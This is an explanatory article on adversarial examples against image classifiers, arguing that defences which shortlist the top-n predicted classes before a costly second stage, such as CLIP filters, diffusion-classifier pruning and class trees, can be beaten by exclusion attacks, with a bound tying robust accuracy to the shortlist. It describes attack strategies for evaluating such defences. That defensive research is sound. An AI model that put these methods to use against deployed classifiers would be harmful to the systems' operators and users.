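# Why defences that consider only the top-n predicted classes can be exploited

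## Background: ranked classes, shortlists and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Some defences against such inputs work in two steps. A fast model ranks every class the image might belong to and keeps the most likely few, and then a slower procedure that is harder to fool picks the answer from those few. This saves a lot of computing because the slower procedure doesn't have to process the other classes. But if an attacker can get the fast model to drop the correct class, the slower procedure cannot choose it.

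### Scores, ranks and top-n accuracy

An image classifier works with a fixed set of $K$ classes. For an input $x$ it computes one raw number $z_i$ per class, and usually turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$f(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Every score is then positive, and the $K$ scores add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write this class as $c(x) = \arg\max_i f(x)_i$ and the correct class as $c^*(x)$.

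Sorting all the scores, instead of just taking the largest, gives a ranking. For example, a classifier with six insect classes ($K = 6$) might give a photograph of a cicada these made-up scores: cicada 0.46, fly 0.21, dragonfly 0.14, lacewing 0.10, damselfly 0.06 and leafhopper 0.03. The classifier's answer is "cicada", which is correct. In the ranking, "fly" is the closest competitor and "leafhopper" the most distant.

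Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs for which the classifier ranks the correct class first. Top-n accuracy is the share for which it ranks the correct class among the first $n$ (many papers write $k$ for $n$). Top-n accuracy never falls as $n$ grows, and when $n$ equals the number of classes $K$, it is 100% for any classifier, including one that guesses.

Top-5 accuracy can be much higher than top-1 accuracy. Athalye and colleagues report that InceptionV3, the network they used, had a top-1 accuracy of 78.0% and a top-5 accuracy of 93.9% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The correct class was therefore ranked second to fifth for about 16% of the images and outside the top five for about 6%, even without an attack.

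Reporting top-5 accuracy on ImageNet is reasonable because, as *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes, many classes are easily confused and some images fit more than one label. Athalye and colleagues give the example of confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman, which may not matter much. Top-$n$ accuracy gives credit for such near misses. When a defence discards every class ranked below $n$, it also measures how often the correct class is still available to the defence.

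### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A computer stores an image $x$ as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to this list to get a new image $x' = x + \delta$. Athalye and colleagues call $x'$ an adversarial example if it is close to $x$ by some measure of distance and $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$.

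"Close" needs a number. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm is the rule for measuring that change. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The L-infinity norm looks only at the largest single change. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so many small changes add up. (Others exist: the L0 norm of *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) counts how many values the attacker touches and ignores by how much.)

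Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, use typical budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Image files commonly store each value on a scale from 0 to 255, so the first budget lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps. The second limits the L2 length of the whole change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the attacker can use the whole L2 budget to move one value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two steps. Using the full L-infinity budget on every value gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

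A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and $\epsilon$. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, one network trained on adversarial examples within an L2 budget kept 84.77% accuracy under L2 attack but 53.32% under L-infinity attack. L2 budgets can also use different scales. Athalye and colleagues normalise their L2 distances by the number of pixels, so their budget of 0.005 cannot be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' 0.5.

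The definition above counts an attack as successful once any wrong class comes first. *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* also tests a stricter criterion, the "top-5-miss", under which an image is adversarial only if its correct class has left the first five. This is the criterion that matters for a defence that keeps a short list, and an attack that aims at it is an exclusion attack: a change to the input that moves the correct class out of the top $n$. The cicada shows the difference, again with made-up scores and with ranks in brackets:

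| Class | Original image | After an ordinary attack | After an exclusion attack, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cicada (correct) | 0.46 (1) | 0.33 (2) | 0.15 (4) |
| fly | 0.21 (2) | 0.38 (1) | 0.29 (1) |
| dragonfly | 0.14 (3) | 0.12 (3) | 0.24 (2) |
| lacewing | 0.10 (4) | 0.09 (4) | 0.18 (3) |
| damselfly | 0.06 (5) | 0.05 (5) | 0.09 (5) |
| leafhopper | 0.03 (6) | 0.03 (6) | 0.05 (6) |

The ordinary attack only has to lift one class above "cicada". The exclusion attack has to lift three.

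*GSBA$^K$* (2025) presents an attack that can target any chosen rank, and demonstrates it on a photograph of a cicada. When the attack was set only to remove the correct class from first place, the classifier's top five became dragonfly, cicada, fly, damselfly, lacewing. When it was set to remove the correct class from the first four places, they became dragonfly, damselfly, lacewing, fly, cicada. Both lists contain the same five insects in a different order. One picture can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a correct class that has lost first place can remain second, where a defence could find it.

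### What the attacker knows and uses

A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence. If the defence makes random choices while it runs, the attacker knows how it makes them but not what they will be. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, so a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) assumes that the outputs a black-box attacker sees are the output probabilities.

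Keeping a classifier's weights secret gives only limited protection. In *ES Attack*, Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020) trained copies of image classifiers using only the classifiers' answers to synthetic images. They then ran a white-box attack on each copy and tried the resulting images on the original. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, between 93.6% and 100% of these attacks worked on the four networks they tested on CIFAR-10 and on a set of house-number photographs. Copying a CIFAR-10 network took about 750 million queries, which they priced at $187,500.

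An attacker with full access to a classifier may still fail to exploit it. The standard white-box method, projected gradient descent, calculates how the classifier's loss (a number that measures how wrong it is) changes with each value in the image. It then shifts the values a little in the direction that raises the loss, trims the result back to within the budget, and repeats. A defence can defeat this method by making the gradient useless, for instance with a step that has no derivative, even though the classifier behind it may be as fragile as before.

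An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. When a defence includes a step with no derivative, Athalye and colleagues run the defence unchanged and replace that step with a smooth approximation only when they compute the gradient. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which were said to withstand white-box attack. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

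The pattern has continued in more recent work. DiffPure is a defence that cleans an image with a diffusion model (a generative model that works by removing noise) before classifying it. Chen and colleagues cut its accuracy under attack from 71.29% to 44.53%, at the same L-infinity budget of 8/255, by computing the exact gradient and choosing a better step size. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation that also controlled the randomness in such defences and measured 16.8% accuracy. The settings may differ in some details, so the three numbers are not strictly comparable, but accuracy fell with each more careful attack.

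Sometimes an attacker also has to construct a smooth quantity to optimise. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack on a defence that accepts an image only if it passes two checks. The classifier's scores must barely move when the defence adds random noise, and a few attack steps must be enough to change the classifier's answer. No obvious smooth quantity captures both checks. A shortlist poses a milder version of the same difficulty, because a class is either on the list or off it, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow.

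### The selector and the second stage

The two-step defence from the opening paragraph can now have a general form. A selector gives each class $i$ a score $g_i(x)$ and keeps the $n$ classes with the highest scores. Call this shortlist $S_n(x)$. A second stage has its own score $h_i(x)$ for each class, computes it only for the classes on the shortlist, and returns the best of them:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{i \in S_n(x)} h_i(x)$$

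The selector has no effect on the answer when $n = K$, and the second stage has none when $n = 1$. Between these values, a smaller $n$ reduces computing time but raises the risk of losing the correct class. The time can matter a good deal when the second stage does a separate calculation for every class. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) gives this computing time as a reason why some diffusion-based defences are impractical to deploy, or even to evaluate fully, on ImageNet.

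Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) use this scheme in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*. Their selector, a fast image classifier called CLIP ResNet-50, keeps its top 20 classes. A diffusion classifier then measures, for each of those classes, how well a diffusion model predicts noise added to the image. On ImageNet, the shortlist cut the time per image from about 1,000 seconds to 150, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.6%. They note that the selector can be poor at picking the single right class as long as its top-20 accuracy is close to 100%.

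That condition is sensible for their purpose, which was to save time on ordinary images, not to propose a defence. But work on robustness also uses shortlists. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) quickly narrow the classes to a manageable subset before the computationally demanding decision. A single model can also do both steps. In *BiGain* (2026), a diffusion classifier runs a few quick trials for every class, discards the classes with the largest errors, and uses the remaining trials on the classes that are left.

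Under the formula, a class that is not on the list cannot be the answer, so the selector's top-$n$ accuracy under attack limits the accuracy of the whole defence. In the last column of the table, the selector ranks "cicada" fourth, so with $n = 3$ the second stage has to choose between fly, dragonfly and lacewing. Even a second stage that was always right when given all six classes would be wrong here. After the ordinary attack, "cicada" is second and stays on the list, so a robust second stage has a fair chance of picking it. An adaptive attacker will therefore target the selector if it is easier to fool than the second stage, which it often will be because designers choose it for speed.

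A shortlist leaks when the correct class falls off it in this way, which removes the correct answer from the procedure. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses "label leakage" differently, to mean that the attacker's perturbation itself points towards the true class. A defence that reverses the perturbation then gets credit for images the undefended model never classified correctly.

Shortlists are also easy to confuse with a practice of some online services, which return only their top $n$ classes, or only the first, to make it harder for customers to train a copy of the model. This practice limits what an outsider sees, but the model still scores all $K$ classes, and Kariyappa and Qureshi note that its accuracy stays the same.

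## Where defences cut the list of classes, and why

Cuts to the list of classes appear in procedures that test each class separately, because these take about twice as long for twice as many classes. An ordinary image classifier would save almost no computation by leaving classes out, since it computes all their scores in one pass.

Analysis by synthesis is a defence of this kind. As Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, it has a separate generative model for each class, a variational autoencoder, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. To score class $y$, the procedure uses gradient descent to search for the $z$ that best accounts for the input $x$:

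$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \Big[ \log p(x \mid z, y) - D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(z, \sigma) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is high when the model for class $y$, given $z$, is likely to produce $x$. The second lowers the score when $z$ is far from the values the model normally works with. The predicted class is the one with the highest $\ell_y$.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this method withstood L0 and L2 attacks better than a network trained on adversarial examples, but it did very badly against L-infinity attacks. MNIST has ten classes, so each image needs ten searches. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the method would need 1,000 trained models and 1,000 searches per image. Wiyatno and colleagues expect it to be hard to scale to many classes.

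The saving from a shortlist is easy to work out. If a procedure runs its model $M$ times for each class, scoring all $K$ classes takes $K \times M$ evaluations. Scoring a shortlist takes $n \times M$, plus whatever the selector costs. With $K = 1{,}000$ and $M = 50$:

$$1{,}000 \times 50 = 50{,}000 \qquad\qquad 10 \times 50 = 500 \quad (n = 10)$$

In the ImageNet experiments of Li and colleagues, 100,000 evaluations took about 1,000 seconds. At that speed, the full procedure would take more than eight minutes per image, while the shortlisted one would take five seconds.

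### How a diffusion classifier scores one class

Many diffusion models accept a text prompt or a class label that describes the image. A diffusion classifier relies on the fact that the noise is usually easier to predict when the description is right. Li and colleagues score a class as follows:

1. Turn the class name into a prompt, such as "a photo of a cicada".
2. Pick a noise level $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and draw random noise $\epsilon$ with one number for every value in the image.
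3. Mix the image and the noise: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so at high noise levels little of the image is left.
4. Give the model the noisy image and the prompt $c$, and let it predict the noise. Call the prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)$.
5. Record the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2$.
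6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with other noise levels and other noise, and average the errors.

The predicted class is the one with the lowest average error. In the notation of the two-step defence, the second-stage score $h_i(x)$ is minus the average error for class $i$. This score is used because, apart from a constant, it approximates a lower bound on the logarithm of $p(x \mid c)$, the probability that the model gives to the image when the class is $c$. If all classes are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' theorem the class with the highest $p(x \mid c)$ is the most probable one given the image.

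Each error depends heavily on the noise the procedure draws. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog. The errors for the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" each varied widely between draws, but the difference between them varied much less. They therefore use the same draws for every class and compare the results. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Clark and Jaini (2023) found that sharing noise cut the number of evaluations their classifier needed to roughly a hundredth on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes.

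Shared noise doesn't weaken security, because every class still gets a score. But the amount of computation still grows with $K$, so designers also remove classes.

### A faster model filters the classes first

The simplest way to shorten the list of classes is to filter it with a second model that needs less compute, like the CLIP filter that Li and colleagues put in front of their diffusion classifier. They set the list length to 20 by intuition, without trying other values.

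The filter works on ordinary images even where CLIP is a poor classifier. On aircraft photographs, CLIP ranked the right model of aircraft first only 19.3% of the time, yet the diffusion classifier's accuracy rose slightly with the filter, from 26.4% to 26.8%. Accuracy also rose on photographs of food and flowers, but fell from 87.3% to 86.4% on Pets, a collection of cat and dog breeds. If the diffusion model's errors stay the same, removing wrong classes can only help, so the fall suggests that CLIP sometimes removed the right breed (unless the two runs differed in some other way). CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a list of 20 removes none of them, and neither the accuracy nor the time changed.

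To remove the correct class, an attacker only needs to change CLIP's ranking so that twenty wrong classes rank above the correct one.

Li and colleagues used the filter only to save time. They left it out of all their other results to avoid confusing the diffusion model's abilities with CLIP's. The same concern applies to any defence built on this design.

### A fixed number of classes survives each round

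A diffusion classifier can also draw up its own shortlist, as in *BiGain*. The main method of Li and colleagues does this in several rounds and keeps a fixed number of classes after each. For ImageNet they used four rounds:

| Round | Classes at the start | New evaluations per class | Evaluations in the round | Classes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 50 |
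| 3 | 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 1 |

The total is 100,000 evaluations, a tenth of the number needed to run 1,000 for every class. The first round, which still includes every class, uses half of them. A selector of this kind needs far more than the 500 evaluations in the earlier calculation.

Chen and colleagues tried much harsher schedules on ImageNet in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. One drops 600 of the 1,000 classes after two evaluations each, cuts the remaining 400 to 80 after five and to 40 after 25, and picks the answer after 50. This takes 5,800 evaluations instead of 50,000. Its accuracy was 58.00%, and the 16 schedules they compared ranged from 54.10% to 59.18%. They list the technique among those that did not help.

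To remove the correct class from such a list, an attacker has to raise that class's average error, or lower the errors of enough other classes, until it is eliminated in one of the rounds. In the first of Li and colleagues' rounds, 500 classes would need lower average errors than the correct class. In the third, ten would be enough, but by then each average includes 500 evaluations.

The attacker gains less here than against the CLIP filter. The early rounds and the final decision use the same kind of error from the same model, so the class that would have the lowest average after 1,000 evaluations is unlikely to rank below 500th after 50. An attacker who can push it that far down would almost certainly have fooled the classifier without the cut too. The cut adds a weakness only where the early average and the full average differ, which is more likely when a class can be eliminated after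 only two evaluations. If a system reuses the same noise draws for every image, a white-box attacker also knows which draws decide the first round and can target them.

Li and colleagues also cut the list of classes only for speed. They picked the schedules by hand based on the number of classes and did little tuning, because they wanted to find out what diffusion models can do, not to build a practical system.

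### A statistical test drops classes

Clark and Jaini let the evidence decide how many classes to drop and when. Their procedure adds noise to the image, scores all remaining classes on the same noisy image, and finds the class with the lowest average error so far. It then compares every other class with this leader. If $d_j$ is the error of a class on draw $j$ minus the leader's error on the same draw, a paired t-test computes

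$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{m}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the differences, $s_d$ their standard deviation and $m$ the number of draws. From $t$ follows a p-value: how likely a difference at least this large would be if the two classes were really equally good. The procedure drops a class when its p-value is below 0.002. It drops nothing until every class has at least 20 scores, and it stops when one class is left or when the remaining classes have 2,000 scores each.

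On CIFAR-100 this pruning reduced the evaluations by a factor of 8 to 10, on top of the factor of about 100 from shared noise. The classifier still needed tens of scores per class on average. Clark and Jaini say it takes too much compute to deploy easily, and they used it to study what diffusion models have learned, so this pruning, too, was for speed.

The strict p-value and the minimum of 20 scores are meant to make losing the correct class unlikely, even though the errors don't fully satisfy the assumptions of a t-test. The procedure repeats the test after every new draw, so the chance of a wrong removal at some point in a run can be higher than the 0.002 of a single test. These precautions limit the risk that an unlucky set of noise draws makes the correct class look worse than it is on the image the classifier received. They don't protect against an attacker who has changed that image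 so that the correct class really is worse.

Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that an attack on the cicada photograph makes the error for "cicada" higher than the error for "fly" by 0.01 on average, and the difference varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 20 draws, $t$ is about 2.2 and the p-value about 0.04, so the defence keeps "cicada". After 60 draws, $t$ is about 3.9 and the p-value is below 0.001, so the defence removes it. The extra draws, which protect the correct class from being removed by chance on an ordinary image, make its removal more certain on the attacked image.

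The attacker therefore has to make only one wrong class consistently better than the correct one, whereas a list of fixed length would require $n$ such classes. But the comparison that removes "cicada" here would have decided the final answer anyway, so the classifier would have answered "fly" even without pruning. The test mostly makes mistakes that the diffusion model would have made later, whereas the CLIP filter can cause mistakes that the diffusion model would have avoided.

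### A threshold on the loss, inside a certified defence

The most interesting case for security is the sift-and-refine algorithm of Chen and colleagues, because it belongs to a system they built for robustness. In the sifting part, the algorithm goes through a few noise levels. At each level it computes one error $e_y$ for every remaining class, finds the class $m$ with the lowest error, and keeps only the classes close to it:

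$$\{\, y : e_y - e_m < \tau \,\}$$

In the refining part, it starts again from zero with the remaining classes, adds up their errors over another set of noise levels, and returns the class with the lowest sum.

This shortlist is longer for images where many classes have similar errors, and shorter where one class has a much lower error than the rest. Chen and colleagues point out that the algorithm therefore takes longer on difficult images.

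A high rank does not protect the correct class under this rule. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, an error of 0.25 for "fly" and 0.31 for "cicada" would remove "cicada" even if it had the second-lowest error of all 1,000 classes. The attacker needs to get one wrong class's error far enough below the correct class's at one noise level, either by raising the correct class's error or by lowering the wrong class's.

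Here the cut and the final decision differ more than in the t-test, because the final decision adds up errors over many noise levels. A class can do badly at one level and still have the lowest sum. When Li and colleagues tried classifying pets with a single noise level, accuracy depended on the level and was highest in the middle of the range. A cut made at an uninformative level could remove a class that the full sum would have chosen, and an attacker who knows the levels can look for the weakest one. A threshold that keeps more classes would make this harder but require more computation.

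Chen and colleagues introduced the cut for speed, although it is part of a defence. To certify an image, they classify many noisy copies of it. Without a cut, this takes about $10^8$ evaluations per ImageNet image, or three million seconds (about 35 days) on a single graphics card. With sift-and-refine, it takes about 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. The cut runs separately on each noisy copy, so the certificate covers it along with the rest of the classifier. If the cut removed the correct class on many copies, fewer images would be certified, but this would not make a certificate false.

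They also state that their speed-ups leave certified robustness intact. This is hard to check for ImageNet because their table of certified accuracy includes their own method only with the shortened list of classes. Running it with the full list on all 512 images they tested would have taken about 49 years on one graphics card.

### Whole branches of a class tree

If the classes form a hierarchy, a classifier can rule out many of them at once. *Just Leaf It* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2024) arranges the ImageNet classes in a seven-level tree, with broad categories such as "animal" near the top and the actual classes at the bottom. Its classifier first scores the broad categories, using the same noise-prediction method but with fewer draws. It keeps the best ones, moves down to their subcategories, and repeats until it reaches single classes. An ordinary diffusion classifier then chooses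 among the classes that remain.

They tried two rules for choosing which categories to keep. One keeps half of the categories at each level, and the other keeps every category whose error is within two standard deviations of the lowest. On ImageNet, the first rule cut the running time from 1,600 to 980 seconds and the second cut it to 650, although another comparison in the same paper gives 980 for the second rule too. Top-1 accuracy hardly changed. It was about 65% without pruning, 64.9% with the first rule and 63.2% with the second.

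The drop in top-5 accuracy, from 89.7% to 86.3% under both rules, is more worrying. It probably happened because pruning sometimes removed a correct class that would otherwise have ranked second to fifth. Losing that class doesn't change the answer on an ordinary image, because it wasn't going to rank first. Correct classes can therefore disappear with little effect on top-1 accuracy, the figure most people look at. On CIFAR-100, where the researchers generated the tree themselves, changing only the pruning ratio moved accuracy between 56.8% and 72.2%, compared with 68.9% without pruning.

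An attacker can make this classifier discard the correct class without changing that class's score, by making one of the categories above it look unlikely. If the classifier drops "insect", it also drops every class under it, including cicada, fly and dragonfly, and never compares the photograph with the word "cicada". The correct class has to survive a cut at every level, so the attacker can target the weakest cut.

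The broadest categories may be the most vulnerable to attack. Shanbhag and colleagues found no variation in the errors when they compared "living thing" with "non-living thing", so they began one level lower. If the errors for two categories barely differ on an unaltered image, a small perturbation might reverse their order. This is a guess, because the researchers ran no attacks on the tree. They present pruning as a way to trade accuracy against speed and mention robust classification only as a possible application.

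### Finding the cut in a working system

A one-sentence description of a defence would probably leave out any of these cuts. Li and colleagues describe the CLIP filter in an appendix, and Chen and colleagues also use an appendix to give the steps of sift-and-refine. The main text of each paper has at most a few sentences on the idea.

The number of model evaluations is a better guide. A reader can multiply the number of classes by the stated evaluations per class, then compare the product with the reported total or the running time. If a diffusion classifier is described as using 50 evaluations per class on ImageNet but uses only 5,800 in total, most of the 1,000 classes can't have received all 50.

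Running time can also help show that a defence cuts the list, if the length of the list depends on the image. The tree-based classifier took 221 seconds for snails and 1,400 seconds for keyboard space bars. Shanbhag and colleagues attribute the gap to the visual complexity of the classes, but any rule that keeps more classes for harder images will produce similar differences. A constant running time doesn't rule out a cut, since a list of exactly 20 classes always takes about the same time.

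Someone with access to the code can look for the cut more directly. Signs of it are a sorting step that keeps the first few entries, a list of how many classes to keep per round, a p-value, a loss threshold or a pruning ratio. Sift-and-refine sets the error of every removed class to infinity before the final comparison, so printing the final scores for all $K$ classes would reveal the cut. The cut may also be outside the defence's code, in a separate model that passes on the classes it ranks highest.

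Chen and colleagues use sift-and-refine to cut the list of classes for ImageNet, but their calculation of the compute needed for CIFAR-10 includes all ten classes. Their certified accuracies for the two datasets therefore describe different procedures, and the CIFAR-10 figures can't show whether the cut is safe.

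## How a shortlist limits accuracy under attack

A few definitions make it possible to state exactly how far the selector limits the accuracy of the whole defence under attack.

### The limit

Let $y$ be the correct class of an image $x$, and let $B(x)$ be all the images an attacker can make from $x$ within the perturbation budget, including $x$ itself. A defence withstands attack on $x$ if it gives the right answer for every image in $B(x)$. Its robust accuracy is the share of images for which it does:

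$$A = \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in B(x)\big]$$

The selector's robust top-n accuracy is the share of images whose correct class stays on the shortlist whatever the attacker does within the budget:

$$R_n = \Pr\big[y \in S_n(x') \ \text{ for every } x' \in B(x)\big]$$

The answer $\hat{y}(x')$ always comes from $S_n(x')$, so if the answer is $y$, then $y$ must be on the list. Every image that counts towards $A$ therefore also counts towards $R_n$:

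$$A \le R_n$$

The argument does not depend on any property of the second stage, so the limit would be the same even if that stage were perfect, secret or extremely compute-intensive. The limit also applies to lists of varying length if $R_n$ is redefined as the share of images whose correct class survives every cut.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) describe this limit in a setting without an attacker in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. They studied how far someone can tune guesses to a test set by repeatedly asking for the score. One of their shortcuts was to guess only among the n classes a model ranked highest, and they note that this can't achieve higher accuracy than the model's top-n accuracy.

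Nobody can try every image in $B(x)$, so $R_n$ is usually unknown. An exclusion attack gives an upper bound. If it removes the correct class from the list for 40% of the images, $R_n is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound. A proof can give a lower bound. *PatchGuard* (2020) reports an ImageNet classifier with a top-5 accuracy of 77.0% on ordinary images. If an attacker controls a patch covering 1% of the pixels, the correct class provably stays in the top five for at least 54.8% of images. With this classifier as the selector, $R_5$ would lie between 54.8% and 77.0%. The lower figure would not guarantee the accuracy of the whole defence, since the second stage can still pick a wrong class from a list that contains the right one.

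### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose a defence shortlists five classes, and its designers test it on 1,000 images, first with an ordinary attack and then with an exclusion attack. Suppose also that in both tests the second stage picks the correct class for 90% of the images whose correct class is on the shortlist.

| | Ordinary attack | Exclusion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class on the shortlist | 950 | 600 |
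| Right answers | 855 | 540 |
| Errors because the correct class was missing | 50 | 400 |
| Errors by the second stage | 95 | 60 |
| Limit for any second stage | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 54% |

Against the exclusion attack, a perfect second stage would add only six percentage points to accuracy. Keeping the correct class on the list for another 200 images would add 18 points with the existing second stage. After seeing only the first test, the designers would probably try to improve the second stage instead, because it made 95 of the 145 errors in that test.

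The fixed 90% is a simplification. A perturbation that leaves the correct class on the shortlist may still make the second stage choose the wrong class, and an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. The true robust accuracy could therefore be below 54%.

### What the limit assumes

$A$ and $R_n$ must refer to the same images, norm and budget. A selector that fails at 8/255 may still work at 4/255, so its failure at 8/255 doesn't limit accuracy at 4/255. If the defence cleans the image before passing it to the selector, $R_n$ must apply to the cleaning step and the selector combined.

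Both quantities also assume an attacker who finds every weakness within the budget. A real attacker who cannot see the selector may miss many of them, so the defence can score above $R_n$ in practice. That higher score does not measure how well the system would do against an attacker who knows more.

If the system may abstain, its accuracy on the images it answers can exceed the 60% limit. Suppose it refuses to answer for 300 of the 400 images whose correct class is missing from the shortlist, and answers the other 700, getting 540 right and 160 wrong. Its accuracy is still 54% across all 1,000 images, but 77% across those it answers. For the 300 refused images, excluding the correct class causes a refusal instead of an error. Whether that is better depends on the use, because an attacker who can force refusals can also stop the system from working.

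A defence can abstain only if it can detect that something is wrong. The second stage might abstain whenever every class on the list fits the image badly. But if the list contains fly, dragonfly and lacewing, one of them may fit a photograph of a cicada well enough to be accepted. An adaptive attacker will look for an image that keeps the correct class off the list without causing the defence to abstain.

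A system that compares all $K$ classes when it is in doubt can recover a correct answer that the shortlist omitted, so its accuracy can exceed $R_n$. The new limit is the share of images for which every perturbation either leaves the correct class on the list or triggers the full comparison. If the full comparison runs for the same 300 images and is right for 80% of them, it adds 240 right answers and raises accuracy to 78%. However, an attacker can force the slow computation as often as they like.

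Random selection needs a different calculation, because the attacker does not know which classes the selector will keep. For each altered image there is now a probability $q(x')$ that the correct class makes the list, and the attacker looks for the image with the lowest one. The limit on expected accuracy is the average of these lowest probabilities:

$$A_{\text{random}} \le \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{x' \in B(x)} q(x')\Big]$$

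Randomness helps only if it keeps $q$ high. On ImageNet, adding five random classes to a list of five would bring back a given excluded class about 0.5% of the time (5 in 995). Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If the correct class makes the list 90% of the time, it will make the list in all of ten independent attempts only about 35% of the time.

### Why shortlists look safe in ordinary tests

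On ordinary images, a fairly short list loses few correct classes. Feldman and colleagues report these accuracies for one ImageNet model, a ResNet-50v2:

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-n accuracy | 75.1% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 95.3% |

If this model selected a shortlist of ten classes, the correct class would be missing, and so impossible to choose, for only 4.7% of the images. Many attacks barely change this percentage because they stop once the top class changes.

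*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) explains why the resulting images are so close to the originals. Square and RayS, which attack by querying the model, tend to stop at the first success to save queries. DeepFool and FAB look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. All four therefore end just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class overtakes the correct one, so the correct class is usually in second place.

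Wu and colleagues added random noise to these images to show how close they are to the boundary. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the noise raised accuracy under the FAB attack from 0.04% to 84.37%, and under DeepFool from 0.83% to 74.57%. Accuracy under projected gradient descent, which keeps raising the loss instead of looking for a minimal change, was zero with or without the noise.

The rank of the correct class after an attack shows the same difference. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, attacked four networks with 10,000 ImageNet images they had classified correctly. DeepFool never pushed the original class below third place, and almost always swapped the first two. They also measured how often each attack pushed the class beyond various ranks up to 100, and took the area under the resulting curve. Projected gradient descent scored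 between 0.68 and 0.83, and DeepFool scored 0.02. So some ordinary attacks do reveal that a selector is weak, although they weren't designed to.

Attacks also tend to demote a class only as far as their goal requires. In the cicada example from *GSBA$^K$*, the correct class always landed just below the ranks the attack had to push it out of. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, measured this over a whole test set. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool changed the top class for every image but never moved the original class out of the top five. An attack built to push it out of the top five did so for 99.6% of the images, while the version built to push it out of the top three removed it from the top five for only 5%.

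This is partly because of how researchers have measured success. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, argue that the usual loss functions favour fooling a network quickly over fooling it strongly. They measure strength by the rank of the correct class after the attack. *Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks using NDCG and Reciprocal Rank* (2022) likewise notes that top-1 accuracy can mislead when an attack merely reorders the top predictions. Tools for a better test have existed for some time. *Foolbox* (2017), a software package for running attacks, lists misclassification and top-k misclassification as separate criteria for success.

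### Two studies, two rankings

Whether the correct class stays on the shortlist after an attack depends only on its new rank, not on how plausible the wrong class was. If a classifier ranks "fly" second on a photograph of a cicada and an attack moves "fly" to first, the attacker has promoted a plausible class, but "cicada" may now be second or sixth.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied the incorrect classes that networks assign to adversarial images. They started with 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly, and attacked them with projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a change to the image that is small as measured by the L2 norm. They counted 289,244 altered images that also fooled a network other than the one used to make them. Many of these were versions of the same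 photographs.

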